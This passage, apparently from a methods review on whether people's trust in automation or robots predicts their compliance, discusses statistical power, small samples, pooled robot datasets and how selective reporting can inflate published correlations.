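| 100 | 0.20 | 32% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 56% |
| 347 | 0.11 | 80% |

Ranes and colleagues studied 17 aviators. If trust and compliance truly correlate at 0.15, about 91 of every 100 studies that size would find no significant link. A null result from a study this small therefore doesn't show that the link is absent, though it makes a very strong link unlikely.

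Low statistical power can also obscure how one thing affects another. Yi and co-authors studied whether consumers' attitudes affect their behaviour only through their intentions. They found that the answer depended partly on the test's statistical power and on how consistently researchers had measured intentions. A small study could similarly miss the effect of trust on the intention to comply, or of that intention on compliance.

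Together, the three robot datasets include almost 400 people, and the average correlation between the inventory and later compliance is about -0.05. If the true correlation were the same in all three, its 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.15 to 0.05, well below a positive correlation of 0.15. The results differ too much between datasets to safely assume this, but small samples no longer convincingly explain the missing positive link.

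### Selective reporting

Measurement error makes correlations look too weak, but selective reporting can make them look too strong. Suppose the true correlation is 0.15 and 100 research teams each test 50 people. A study of this size needs a correlation of at least 0.28 in either direction to reach significance, so about 18 teams will get a significant result. If only those 18 publish, their correlations will average about 0.34, more than twice the true value.

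The same thing can happen within a single paper. Wiczorek and Meyer, for example, gave a figure only for their significant correlation. Patton's average may be too high because she had to leave out papers that didn't report the statistics she needed.

Selective reporting can't have removed every weak result, because 8 of the 25 correlations in her table are negative and many others are close to zero. Some researchers may prefer to publish a null result, since it challenges a common assumption about trust. Nobody has measured how much selective reporting has affected this average, but a modest amount could cancel out the correction for measurement error. If the average without selective reporting were 0.10, the correction would raise it to only 0.14.
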